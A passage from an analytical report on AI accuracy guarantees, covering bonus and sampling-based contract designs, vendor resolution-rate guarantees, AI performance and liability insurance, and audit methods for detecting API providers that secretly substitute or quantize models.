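The company could instead pay a low basic fee plus a bonus if the error rate is low enough. A bonus of a little over $3 million for reaching a 1% error rate would cover the cost of the improvement, and the company would avoid $10 million of harm. The penalty rule is much less of an obstacle to a bonus, because a provider that misses one has not necessarily broken a promise. A cap on damages doesn't normally limit the bonus either, because the bonus is part of the price.

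*Makdessi* offers some support for this. The seller of an advertising business had promised not to compete with it, and he lost the remaining instalments of the sale price when he broke that promise. The court upheld the clause, which the lead judgment described as in reality a price adjustment. But the judges also said they would look at a clause's substance, not its form. If a provider's real price is $600,000 and the contract states a price of $20 million with a "discount" for accuracy that changes with each proven error, a court might well question whether the discount is really a price adjustment.

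A bonus shifts the burden of proof to the provider, which must show that it earned the payment, while under a damages clause the company would have to show that the errors happened. That helps the company, but the company now has a reason to exaggerate errors, because it saves $3 million if the model appears to fail. A bonus based on the company's own complaints would also reward the provider when errors go unnoticed, so the parties still need someone else to measure the error rate.

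### Paying on a sampled error rate

Suppose an independent grader checks 2,000 answers chosen at random from the million. Each sampled answer stands for 500, so the provider pays $500,000 for each error the grader finds. At an error rate of 2%, the grader should find about 40 errors, and the provider pays about $20 million. At 1%, it pays about $10 million. The incentive is the same as with the $20,000 multiplier, but the parties choose the share of answers to check instead of guessing how many errors the company would notice. The provider can't lower the payment by making mistakes sound plausible unless they also fool the grader. If each check costs $50, the sample costs $100,000.

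The payment is also easier to defend in court because it is an estimate of the actual loss. A judge might still worry that the amount depends on which answers the grader happened to draw. With a true error rate of 1%, it would typically be between about $8 million and $12 million.

The parties can reduce the sums by having the provider pay only for errors above the promised 1%. The provider then pays about $10 million at a 2% error rate. At exactly 1%, it still pays about $0.9 million on average, because some samples happen to show a higher rate. Improving from 2% to 1% therefore saves it about $9 million, so Craswell's point about changes in the bill is useful to people drafting contracts. A cap of about $4 million would be enough to make the improvement worthwhile, compared with more than $13 million under the multiplier. But the provider has much less reason to go below 1%.

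### Statistical contracts

The required bonus depends on how well the test can tell a good model from a bad one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) works out its size for a provider that secretly chooses which of several models to run. An automatic evaluator scores each answer, and the buyer pays according to the score. The buyer can pay nothing but cannot fine the provider. The buyer knows how often each model earns each score, but knows only an upper limit on what the provider would save by using a cheaper model.

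Let *a* be the chance that the test passes the cheap model (the buyer's risk) and *b* the chance that it fails the good one (the seller's risk). Running the good model therefore raises the provider's chance of a bonus from *a* to 1 − *b*. If the provider saves *c* by cheating, the bonus must be at least

*c* ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*).

Saig and colleagues proved that the contract with the lowest maximum payment uses the test with the lowest *a* + *b*, even when the provider has many cheaper models. Similarly, the contract with the lowest average payment uses the test with the lowest ratio of cheap models wrongly passed to good models correctly passed.

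In the example, *c* is the $3 million that the provider saves by not improving the model. With the test from the invoice clause, both risks are about 5%, so the bonus must be at least $3 million ÷ 0.9, or about $3.3 million. Suppose the company instead paid for each right answer separately. The improvement costs $3 per answer, the worse model is right 98% of the time, and the better model is wrong 1% of the time. The payment for each right answer would then have to be $3 ÷ (1 − 0.98 − 0.01) = $300, or about $297 million a year in total. The parties should judge many answers together because a single answer is very weak evidence of which model produced it.

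This calculation doesn't use the $1,000 harm per error, which the buyer needs only to decide whether the improvement is worth paying for. The bonus is therefore much smaller than the payments under the multiplier, but the buyer needs some idea of the provider's costs.

Saig and colleagues calculated contract payments for the Llama 2 and Code Llama families, each with a small, a medium and a large model. They estimated costs from electricity use and set the payments so that the provider would choose the largest model. On two sets of programming problems, the buyer's uncertainty about costs raised the necessary payment by about 15%. The easier set needed the larger payment because the models' success rates were closer together on it. For conversation, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never paid less for a better score, the one with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing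 for poor answers, a basic rate for most others and extra for the best.

These are calculations from benchmark results, and no real provider was offered the contracts. The theory also assumes that both sides know how each model scores on the buyer's work, which is fairly realistic for code with agreed tests. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) extends the approach to a provider that secretly chooses both the model and how many tokens to use. In its simulations, buyer and provider learned to behave roughly as the theory predicts. The paper leaves tasks without a known right answer to future research.

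### Paying for a second opinion

A buyer can save money by running a cheap check first and paying for a careful one only when the first result justifies it. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of a company that buys code from an AI service. The company can see for free whether the code compiles, and can then pay a programmer to review it. The contract states which results will lead to a review and what the provider earns after each outcome.

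The cost of checking can cancel out the entire gain from a better service. In one of their examples, a better service is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1, but the buyer can verify it only by paying 1 for an inspection. The two costs add up to the full value of the service, so the buyer ends up with nothing. In the running example, the improvement is worth $7 million a year more than it costs, so a guarantee would be pointless if measuring the error rate also cost $7 million a year.

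Random inspection cuts the buyer's costs, but there is no best contract, because the buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more for each good answer it finds. Suppose it inspects one answer in ten and pays $100 for each good one it finds. If it inspected one in a hundred and paid $1,000 instead, the provider's average reward would be the same and the buyer would save nine-tenths of the inspection cost. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying $10,000 would save even more. Polinsky and Shavell describe the equivalent for fines, where a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance and costs less to enforce. They add that very high fines become less attractive when people dislike risk. A small AI provider would probably dislike a contract that paid it nothing in most years.

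As one solution, Garbuz and colleagues propose that an inspection may reduce the payment but never raise it. This fits code review, which mostly finds faults, and it stops payments from growing without limit. Random inspection can still help, though perhaps not by much. In one numerical example, it lowered the buyer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on data from 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. The free check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive check compared the answer with a reference answer and was priced as human work. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further. The buyer ran the expensive check on every short answer and paid $0.47 if the answer beat the reference. Assuming that each answer that beat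 the reference was worth $2, the buyer gained $1.00 on average, 14% more than with the best contract that didn't adapt.

That gain depends on a link between length and quality that a provider could easily break, for instance by telling a cheap model to keep its answers short. The theory doesn't cover this, because it lets the provider choose only between models. A second experiment used coding tasks, with two tests as the first check and eight more as the second. When testing was cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests after the code had passed both of the first ones. As testing became more expensive, it was better to run them only after the code had failed both, and eventually it was better not to run them at all.

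### When the buyer can leave at any time

All of these contracts have a fixed length, but many buyers can cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make a sensible payment rule fail. Suppose the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, as someone who wants a single theorem proved might. The provider gets one payment however long the job takes, so it picks the model with the lowest cost per success. In one set of coding results, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much to run, so the provider would use Sonnet. A contract that pays only if every answer is right fails if the buyer leaves after the first mistake, because the provider never gets paid.

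Their solution is to keep a running score of the evidence and pay the provider a fixed sum if the score favours the good model when the buyer leaves. The score starts at 1. After each answer, the parties multiply it by the cheap model's chance of that result (right or wrong) divided by the good model's. If the cheap model's error rate is 2% and the good model's is 1%, each wrong answer doubles the score (0.02 ÷ 0.01) and each right one lowers it by about 1% (0.98 ÷ 0.99). The provider gets paid if the final score is 1 or less, which means that no more than about one answer in 69 was wrong.

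This rule requires the smallest maximum payment, but an honest provider may lose everything because of an early mistake. The parties can allow a higher score. If the provider gets paid unless the score is above 20, an honest one will lose its payment at most 5% of the time, no matter when the buyer chooses to leave. The buyer then has to offer a larger sum, because a cheap model is also more likely to pass. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the buyer has enough bargaining power to set such terms, which is doubtful for most customers of a large developer.

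### The buyer's own care

Some losses are partly the customer's fault, because its staff write vague prompts or skip the review that would have caught a mistake. Suppose the customer could avoid $2 million of harm a year by spending $600,000 on clearer prompts and closer review. Without a guarantee, it would spend the money. If the provider compensates it in full on average, it has nothing to gain from doing so.

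The multiplier makes it more tempting to provoke errors. A company that receives $20,000 for a $1,000 error makes $19,000 on every error it can prove, so it may start asking questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Even an honest company would search harder for errors. If that raised the detection probability from 5% to 10%, the provider would pay, on average, twice the harm it caused.

No division of the losses gives both the provider and the company the full incentive to take precautions, because neither bears the other's share. But partial incentives may be enough. If the provider bears half the losses, it saves $5 million by spending $3 million, and the company saves $1 million by spending $600,000, so both will take precautions. In this example, any share for the provider between 30% and 70% works. If either precaution saved much less relative to its cost, there might be no share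 that worked for both. An insurer that took over the provider's payments would have to worry about whether both were careful.

The provider's payment also doesn't have to go to the company. Craswell notes that most differences between fines paid to the state and damages paid to victims don't affect deterrence. The parties could therefore agree that the provider pays the full amount, with part going to a third party, perhaps to fund future grading. But once the provider owes the money, both sides would rather settle privately and split the third party's share.

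Paying on a sample solves the problem of skipped review fairly well. If the grader draws answers before the company has reviewed them, the payment is the same whether or not the company later catches a mistake, so the company still gains the full $1,000 from catching each error. Vague prompts are a harder problem because they raise the error rate in the sample. The contract could list what a question must include and exclude from the sample any question that falls short, but the company would then have no guarantee on the questions its staff wrote badly.

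## Guarantees and insurance already on sale

Some sellers already pay out when an AI product misses a stated target. They mostly sell customer-service bots or narrow predictive models, and the target depends on something both sides can measure, such as the number of chats that end without a complaint or house sale prices. For general-purpose models, insurers mainly offer liability cover, which pays after somebody makes a claim but doesn't guarantee any error rate.

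### Paying for each resolved conversation

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells a support agent called Fin that answers questions by chat and email. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome. The main outcome is a resolution, which means Fin answered and the customer either confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help. Intercom assumes a customer has left after 24 hours of silence. It also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure designed to end in a handover to a person.

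Intercom offers two guarantees. Under the first, described in *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, a new customer who is unhappy within 90 days can get back up to $1 million of the fees it has paid, "no questions asked", after at least 250 paid conversations. However, the legal terms in *Fin Guarantee* (2025) let Intercom refuse a request it finds was made in bad faith and withdraw the offer at any time. This guarantee needs no definition of an error, but it only helps customers who realise they have a reason to be unhappy.

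The second guarantee is closer to a promise about performance. Intercom pays $1 million if Fin fails to reach a resolution rate of 65%, which it says is the rate human staff achieve. To qualify, a customer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, use Intercom's or Zendesk's helpdesk software, and not have used Fin's other promotions. At the list price and a 65% resolution rate, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month would pay about $161,000 a month, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees.

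Intercom is probably not taking a large risk. Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* reports an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, well above the target, and customers must apply to join. With 250,000 conversations a month, random variation would change the measured rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The payment is also the same whether Fin reaches 64% or 30%.

### What silence hides

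Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. In 270 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, and in 400 the customer says nothing more. Intercom would report a resolution rate of 67% and charge for 670 resolutions. If a fifth of the silent customers had received a wrong answer, the true rate would be (270 + 320) ÷ 1,000 = 59%, six points below the 65% target that Fin appeared to meet. Just 21 wrong answers among the 400 silent conversations would bring the true rate below 65%.

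Some of the 270 confirmed answers may be wrong too. A customer who thanks the bot for explaining a refund policy may not find out until later that no such policy exists.

Intercom corrects for some failures by removing the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation also doesn't count as a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. But it does count if a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer. It can also count if the customer asks for a person, but Fin is set up to collect more information first and the customer gives up then.

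An Intercom customer, bosbeest (2025), checked its own records and reported in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin had taken part in 40 conversations over four weeks, of which Intercom had marked 16 (40%) as resolved. The customer judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%. (The post puts the true rate at 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) This is a tiny sample from one unhappy customer, so it is weak evidence of Fin's usual accuracy, but it does show that Intercom's resolution rate can differ widely from the customer's.

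The same discussion shows that a better rule is hard to write, because either side can exploit a signal it partly controls. Intercom had told customers at an event that it wouldn't charge for a conversation if their staff replied after Fin. It then said this was a mistake, and that the charge stands unless the end customer asks for more help. Under the first rule, a company could have avoided the fee by having its staff add a message to every chat.

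Counting silence as success is still more sensible than ignoring it, because many satisfied people close a chat without saying thank you. Counting only the confirmed answers in the example would give a rate of 27%, much further from the truth than 67%. Checking a random sample of the silent conversations would improve the estimate. At two minutes each, a support worker could check 1,000 in about 33 hours, enough to measure the share of wrong answers to within about 2.5 percentage points. That would be a small expense for a customer that pays $161,000 a month.

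### An AI check and a list of exceptions

Zendesk, which competes with Intercom, uses an AI model to check conversations before charging for them. According to its help page, a conversation with its standard messaging bot counts as a resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI evaluation finds the bot's response relevant. For its advanced bots, a language model assesses from the conversation whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request without human help.

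This check should catch many of the cases where the bot plainly failed to answer a question and the customer went silent. If it rejected 50 of the 80 wrong answers in the example and none of the right ones, the reported rate would fall from 67% to 62%. However, the language model judges the text of the conversation, so a clear, polite and false answer may well pass. Zendesk also runs the check itself and earns money from each conversation that passes. In one of its older products, a customer's click on a single suggested article can count as a resolution.

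Other vendors promise higher rates on fewer questions. One of the conditions for a refund from Fini (2024) is that its bot resolves less than 90% of "eligible queries". If only 60% of a company's queries were eligible, a bot could meet that target while resolving 54% of all queries. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* excludes conversations such as fraud reviews and legal escalations if the customer's policy reserves them for people. These exceptions are reasonable, but a buyer can't compare two vendors' headline percentages without also comparing their exceptions.

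### Insurance against a missed accuracy target

Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has sold cover for AI performance since 2018 and now calls it aiSure. In one version, a vendor guarantees its model's performance to a customer, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its fraud detector will catch every fraudulent transaction. If the detector misses one, the payout equals the loss. Another version covers companies' own losses from the models they use, even if neither the vendor nor the user is legally at fault.

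In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling this kind of cover to AI vendors, with limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) likens it to parametric insurance, which pays when a measured figure crosses an agreed threshold. Other policies still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

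Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples of targets in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A model that values houses might have to come within 10% of the final sale price. A quality-control system might have to detect 95% of defects, and a fraud detector 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy states the target, and existing data on actual outcomes shows whether the model met it.

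Nobody has to hire an expert to grade these models, because businesses record sale prices and disputed payments anyway. The data can still be incomplete. Checking that a model caught 98% of frauds requires knowing how many frauds there were, and some victims never notice. A house that doesn't sell has no sale price to compare with the valuation. The parties can make the target measurable by counting only reported frauds and houses that sell, but this again replaces correctness with a signal.

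The customers named in Munich Re's *aiSure* mostly sell narrow predictive models that assess loan applicants, detect fraud and malware, or warn of earthquakes. One customer, Barker, values luxury assets used as collateral and pays the difference if its valuation is wrong. Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative ones, but it offers separate liability cover for the risks particular to generative models, such as hallucinations and copyright infringement.

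### Liability cover for general-purpose models

Armilla sells AI insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. As of November 2026, Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offered coverage of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. The policy covers other people's financial losses from inaccurate outputs and hallucinations, mistakes by AI agents, and some privacy and regulatory claims. In one of Armilla's example scenarios, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers sue, and the insurer pays the part of the settlement above the deductible.

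Another scenario is more like an error-rate guarantee. The policy for a company's purchasing agent includes a target for order accuracy. When the agent falls below the target and sends orders to the wrong suppliers, the insurer covers the clients' claims. This is a narrow task, even if a general-purpose model performs it, because the client can name the right supplier for each order. Armilla has also insured a promise by the vendor MKIII about the accuracy of a loan model. Munich Re includes MKIII among its examples too, which may be a sign that there are few such deals.

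The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance with audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). Its cover includes hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leaks, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 26 insurance products and exclusions. The paper relies on public descriptions rather than signed policies, and warns that what an insurer advertises may differ from what it would pay.

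| Product | What triggers payment | What settles the matter | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin's $1 million guarantee | Resolution rate below 65% | Confirmed and silent endings | Large customers only; fixed sum |
| aiSure through Mosaic | Accuracy below the target in the policy | Later outcomes, such as sale prices | 15 million; no outages or data breaches |
| Armilla | Someone claims for a loss caused by AI | The claim, and sometimes an agreed metric | $25 million, or $5 million per model |
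| AIUC | Someone claims for a loss caused by an AI agent | The claim | $50 million; unclear for failures of a shared model |

Liability insurance doesn't require measuring an error rate, but it pays only for errors that somebody notices. It also generally pays only what the policyholder owes, so even if the provider had a $25 million policy, the property fund couldn't recover more than the $120,000 cap in its contract. A buyer who asks a provider for proof of insurance should therefore also ask it to raise the cap.

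Some insurance doesn't cover ordinary customers of general-purpose models. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this limit to what insurers can inspect. A company that controls its model can show the insurer its training data and tests, but a customer using someone else's model usually can't.

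### What an insurer needs to set a price

The insurer of a performance guarantee needs to know the chance *q* that the model will miss its target during the policy and the sum *L* that it would then have to pay. The premium must cover at least

*q* × *L*,

plus the insurer's expenses and a charge for bearing the risk. If *q* is 2% and *L* is $1 million, that minimum is $20,000.

*L* is fairly easy to estimate under a guarantee because the contract can fix or limit it. Liability claims vary far more in size. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

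The chance of missing the target is harder to estimate. Munich Re first examines how the developer built, monitors and updates the model, then estimates the risk from the model's past performance. A bank's fraud detector may produce thousands of predictions a day, and within months the bank knows how most of them turned out. A general-purpose model that writes market reports has no such record, because nobody finds out which reports were right.

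A short record doesn't help much either. Suppose a model has met its monthly target 12 times in a row. If the months are independent, an insurer that knows nothing else can be 95% confident only that the chance of a miss is below about 22% a month. The minimum premium for a $1 million payment could be anything from almost nothing to about $220,000 a month. Graded answers from each month would narrow the range a lot, but only for that buyer's mix of tasks and that version of the model.

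*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, argues that insurers can't wait for years of claims data, because the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. It proposes that insurers set prices using scores from performance tests instead. This is a sensible way to start, but the scores would need the same protection from gaming as a benchmark in a contract.

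The vendor also knows more about its model than the insurer does. Insurance at the average price is a bargain for a vendor whose private tests show that its model will probably miss the target. Vendors with better models may find the same price too high and decline to buy it, which raises the average risk of those who remain insured. CSIS considers this gap in knowledge the most basic obstacle to insuring AI.

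### One faulty update, many claims

Even an insurer that knew *q* exactly could go bankrupt if many of the vendors it insured relied on the same model. Suppose it insures 1,000 vendors, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It should expect 20 claims, totaling $20 million. If the vendors' failures are independent, the chance of more than 35 claims is less than one in a thousand, so $35 million would almost always be enough to cover the claims.

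Now suppose all 1,000 vendors use the same model, and the 2% is the yearly chance that an update makes the model miss every vendor's target. The average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes $1 billion in the other.

Spreading the policies over several models gives limited protection because there are few to choose from. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If the insurer divided its vendors equally among three models, each with a 2% chance of a bad update in a given year, the chance of at least one bad update that year would be 5.9%. Each would cost about $333 million.

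Real failures would probably be less uniform. Vendors pin different versions and use the model for different tasks, and a fault may affect only some requests, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4. Still, Munich Re points out that a model will keep making the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, as quoted by CSIS, that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

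The same concern limits how much insurance the developers can buy for themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks.

Insurers can limit each guarantee, charge according to how much a customer uses the model, and require regular performance reports. Leung and colleagues see such features in aiSure, but they found no public product that covers one model's failure across many policyholders. They discuss larger solutions, such as shared insurance pools, bonds that pay out after a disaster, and government support. The bonds would need an agreed trigger, but a trigger such as an outage or a model's withdrawal may not closely match what customers lost.

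Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that can't yet be insured, such as those caused by upstream model providers' failures. That would keep the insurer solvent but remove cover in one of the cases where a buyer most needs it. If a vendor's invoice tool began making errors, the vendor would also have to prove that its own software was at fault and not the model underneath.

### What other insurers have stopped covering

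While specialist insurers add AI cover, many general insurers are preparing to remove it. Most older policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover an AI error depends on how a court reads them. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an AIUC estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, and notes that AIUC has a commercial interest because it sells explicit AI cover.

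In the US, the company Verisk writes standard policy wording through its Insurance Services Office. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to add Verisk's exclusion for generative AI to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and some harms from advertising. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

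Some insurers want broader wording. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI had played a part. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to reports that CSIS cites. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

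These exclusions matter less for an error-rate guarantee than their number suggests, because general liability policies never covered purely financial losses from wrong answers well. Technology companies usually insure those losses under a technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in their professional work. Since before generative AI, these policies have commonly excluded liabilities that a company takes on by contract. Armilla's *AI Insurance* warns that this exclusion applies to many performance guarantees in service-level agreements. Armilla sells cover for this gap, so it has a reason to stress it. Still, a provider considering a promise of a 2% error rate should check its policy first, since the promise may create a liability that its insurer won't pay.

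### Few disclosed payouts

There is almost no public evidence of how these products perform when something goes wrong. Leung and colleagues found too little published claims history for an outsider to judge any of the AI insurance products they examined. Armilla and AIUC are too new to have much claims history. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 but doesn't publish losses for aiSure. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already had "claims experience", but the article doesn't give the number of claims or the amount paid. Intercom's pages on its guarantee don't report any refunds or $1 million payments.

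A lack of known payouts could mean that the models meet their targets, that the sellers chose easy targets, or that customers didn't notice the failures. Leung and colleagues describe a related study of 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, which found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the data change. Yet seven of the insurance products cover drift. Drift may rarely do harm, or the incident count may understate the problem because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't produce an event for anyone to report.

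So far, sellers and insurers have offered guarantees where the parties can agree on a signal of correctness, though some signals are much more reliable than others. A sale price is close to the value a valuation model is built to predict, while a customer's silence is only weak evidence that an answer was right. The property fund's lease summaries produce neither signal. The fund could create one by having a lawyer grade a random sample each month, and after a year or two an insurer might have enough data to cover a promise of 2%. But the fund and its provider would have to pay for the grading, and redo much of it when the provider retired the model.

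## How a buyer can check which model produced the answer

A provider that can't prove its answers are right may still be able to prove that it used the model, version, numerical precision and amount of computation the buyer ordered. In the economics of credence goods, this corresponds to verifying the input. Such verification helped little in laboratory experiments, where the seller chose the treatment. It could be more useful to a company that has picked and tested a model itself, because the provider then has less to choose.

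### Why a provider might switch models

Suppose a reseller charges $12 per million tokens for a large model that costs it $10, while a small model would cost it $1 (the numbers are invented). If it secretly sends one request in ten to the small model, its profit per million tokens rises 45%, from $2 to $2.90. If the large model gets 2% of answers wrong and the small one 6%, the buyer's error rate rises only to 2.4%, an increase the buyer would usually miss when checking a few hundred answers a month.

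A provider can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. This may do little harm. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice exam at its usual precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The paper also notes that a provider may switch models without meaning to cheat, for instance when the requested one is overloaded.

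### What audits have found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services' answers differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model's would. The test doesn't show whether the cause was quantization, a changed setting or a fault. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

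Unofficial resellers of closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, seem to be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them. Of the 24 model services they checked, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and another three differed noticeably from the official version. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On models the researchers had set up themselves, the same test wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Most of the 17 resellers are individuals who don't disclose who they are. The results don't cover models bought directly from OpenAI or Google.

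Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. They report silent model substitutions, lost conversation history and bills that differed from the published prices. In one test, to check whether a gateway had silently dropped earlier text, they stated a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed it midway and asked for it at the end.

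### Comparing answers with a reference

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave the name of their family, but their answers about their size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction can also make one model identify itself as another.

The test that Gao and colleagues used needs a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts, ten times each on average, to the service and to the copy. Even an honest service will word its answers differently each time, so the auditor counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and calculates

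average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

The result should be close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model. To see how large the result could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. In simulations, the test's median chance of detecting an altered model was 77%. Each audit of a real service cost less than $1.

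A provider can defeat the test by cheating only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized model produced a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. Honest providers also use different settings, and an auditor who allows for those differences will miss more cheating.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method meant to address both problems. The method runs each answer through a copy of the promised model and measures how unlikely that model was to produce the text. A change in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for the common shift and counts the answers whose scores are still unusual. In 13 of 16 tests, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting that 10% of the answers had been substituted. For each of 26 honest services,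 it wrongly flagged no more than 7% of simulated audits. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But in one test, it detected a swap to the previous release of the same model only 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. A buyer who has paid for a pinned version would particularly want to detect that swap.

The test in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even less text. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47. Bruckner collected one-word answers like these from 165 models for $34.44. Checking one service takes about 240 questions and costs a few cents at most. With the full set of questions, and the threshold set so that both error rates are equal, the test fails 7.3% of honest services and passes 7.3% of impostors.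 If one service in 20 were an impostor, about 60% of the services that failed would be honest. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a breach of contract. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model, and in 10 pairs the two providers' answers differed strongly. Permitted quantization or updated weights could explain some of these differences.

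All these tests are weaker if the provider can recognise them, because it could then send the test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) found that the questions most sensitive to a change of model can also be easier for a dishonest provider to spot. A buyer's ordinary requests are probably the safest test questions, since a provider can't single them out.

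### When the buyer has no copy

A buyer can't run a closed model on its own hardware, but if it uses a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) makes this comparison using questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and rejected none of the 16 controls that used the advertised model. In simulations, it had a 95% chance of detecting a reseller that sent as few as 15% of requests to another model.

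This doesn't help a buyer who deals directly with the developer, because the official service is then the one in doubt. The buyer can still save a sample of answers when it first tests the model and compare later answers with that sample. The comparison can't show that the model it tested was the one advertised, but this matters less for a guarantee, because the buyer mainly wants to keep getting the model it tested.

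The amount of computation is harder to check. Bruckner found prominent models that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer and showed no reasoning, so a customer couldn't see what the extra tokens were for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a reference copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a closed model's identity from the reasoning summaries its provider displays. Both proposals date from autumn 2026, so a contract can hardly rely on them yet.

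### Fingerprints of the computation

A cooperating provider can supply better evidence than its answers alone. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a small record of the model's internal calculations. For each token, the last layer of a small Llama model produces 4,096 numbers. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest, which vary least between machines, and compresses them into a 258-byte record. A checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process the whole text at once.

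In experiments by Ong and colleagues, the method caught every wrong model, altered prompt and reduction in precision, with no false alarms. They acknowledge that 8-bit precision and slight retraining are harder to detect. A dishonest provider could also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the text through the promised model to produce a valid record. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiFR* that the provider would then have to pay for the computation it wanted to avoid. But they note that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing one, so the provider would still save some money.

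One of their own methods closes this gap by checking how the model chose its words. A model picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. If the checker knows the seed, its copy of the model should pick the same token as the provider's at almost every step (more than 98% of the time in their tests). Text from another model matches less often. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model reduced to 4-bit precision almost without error. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and the checker needs to process only a sample of the answers.

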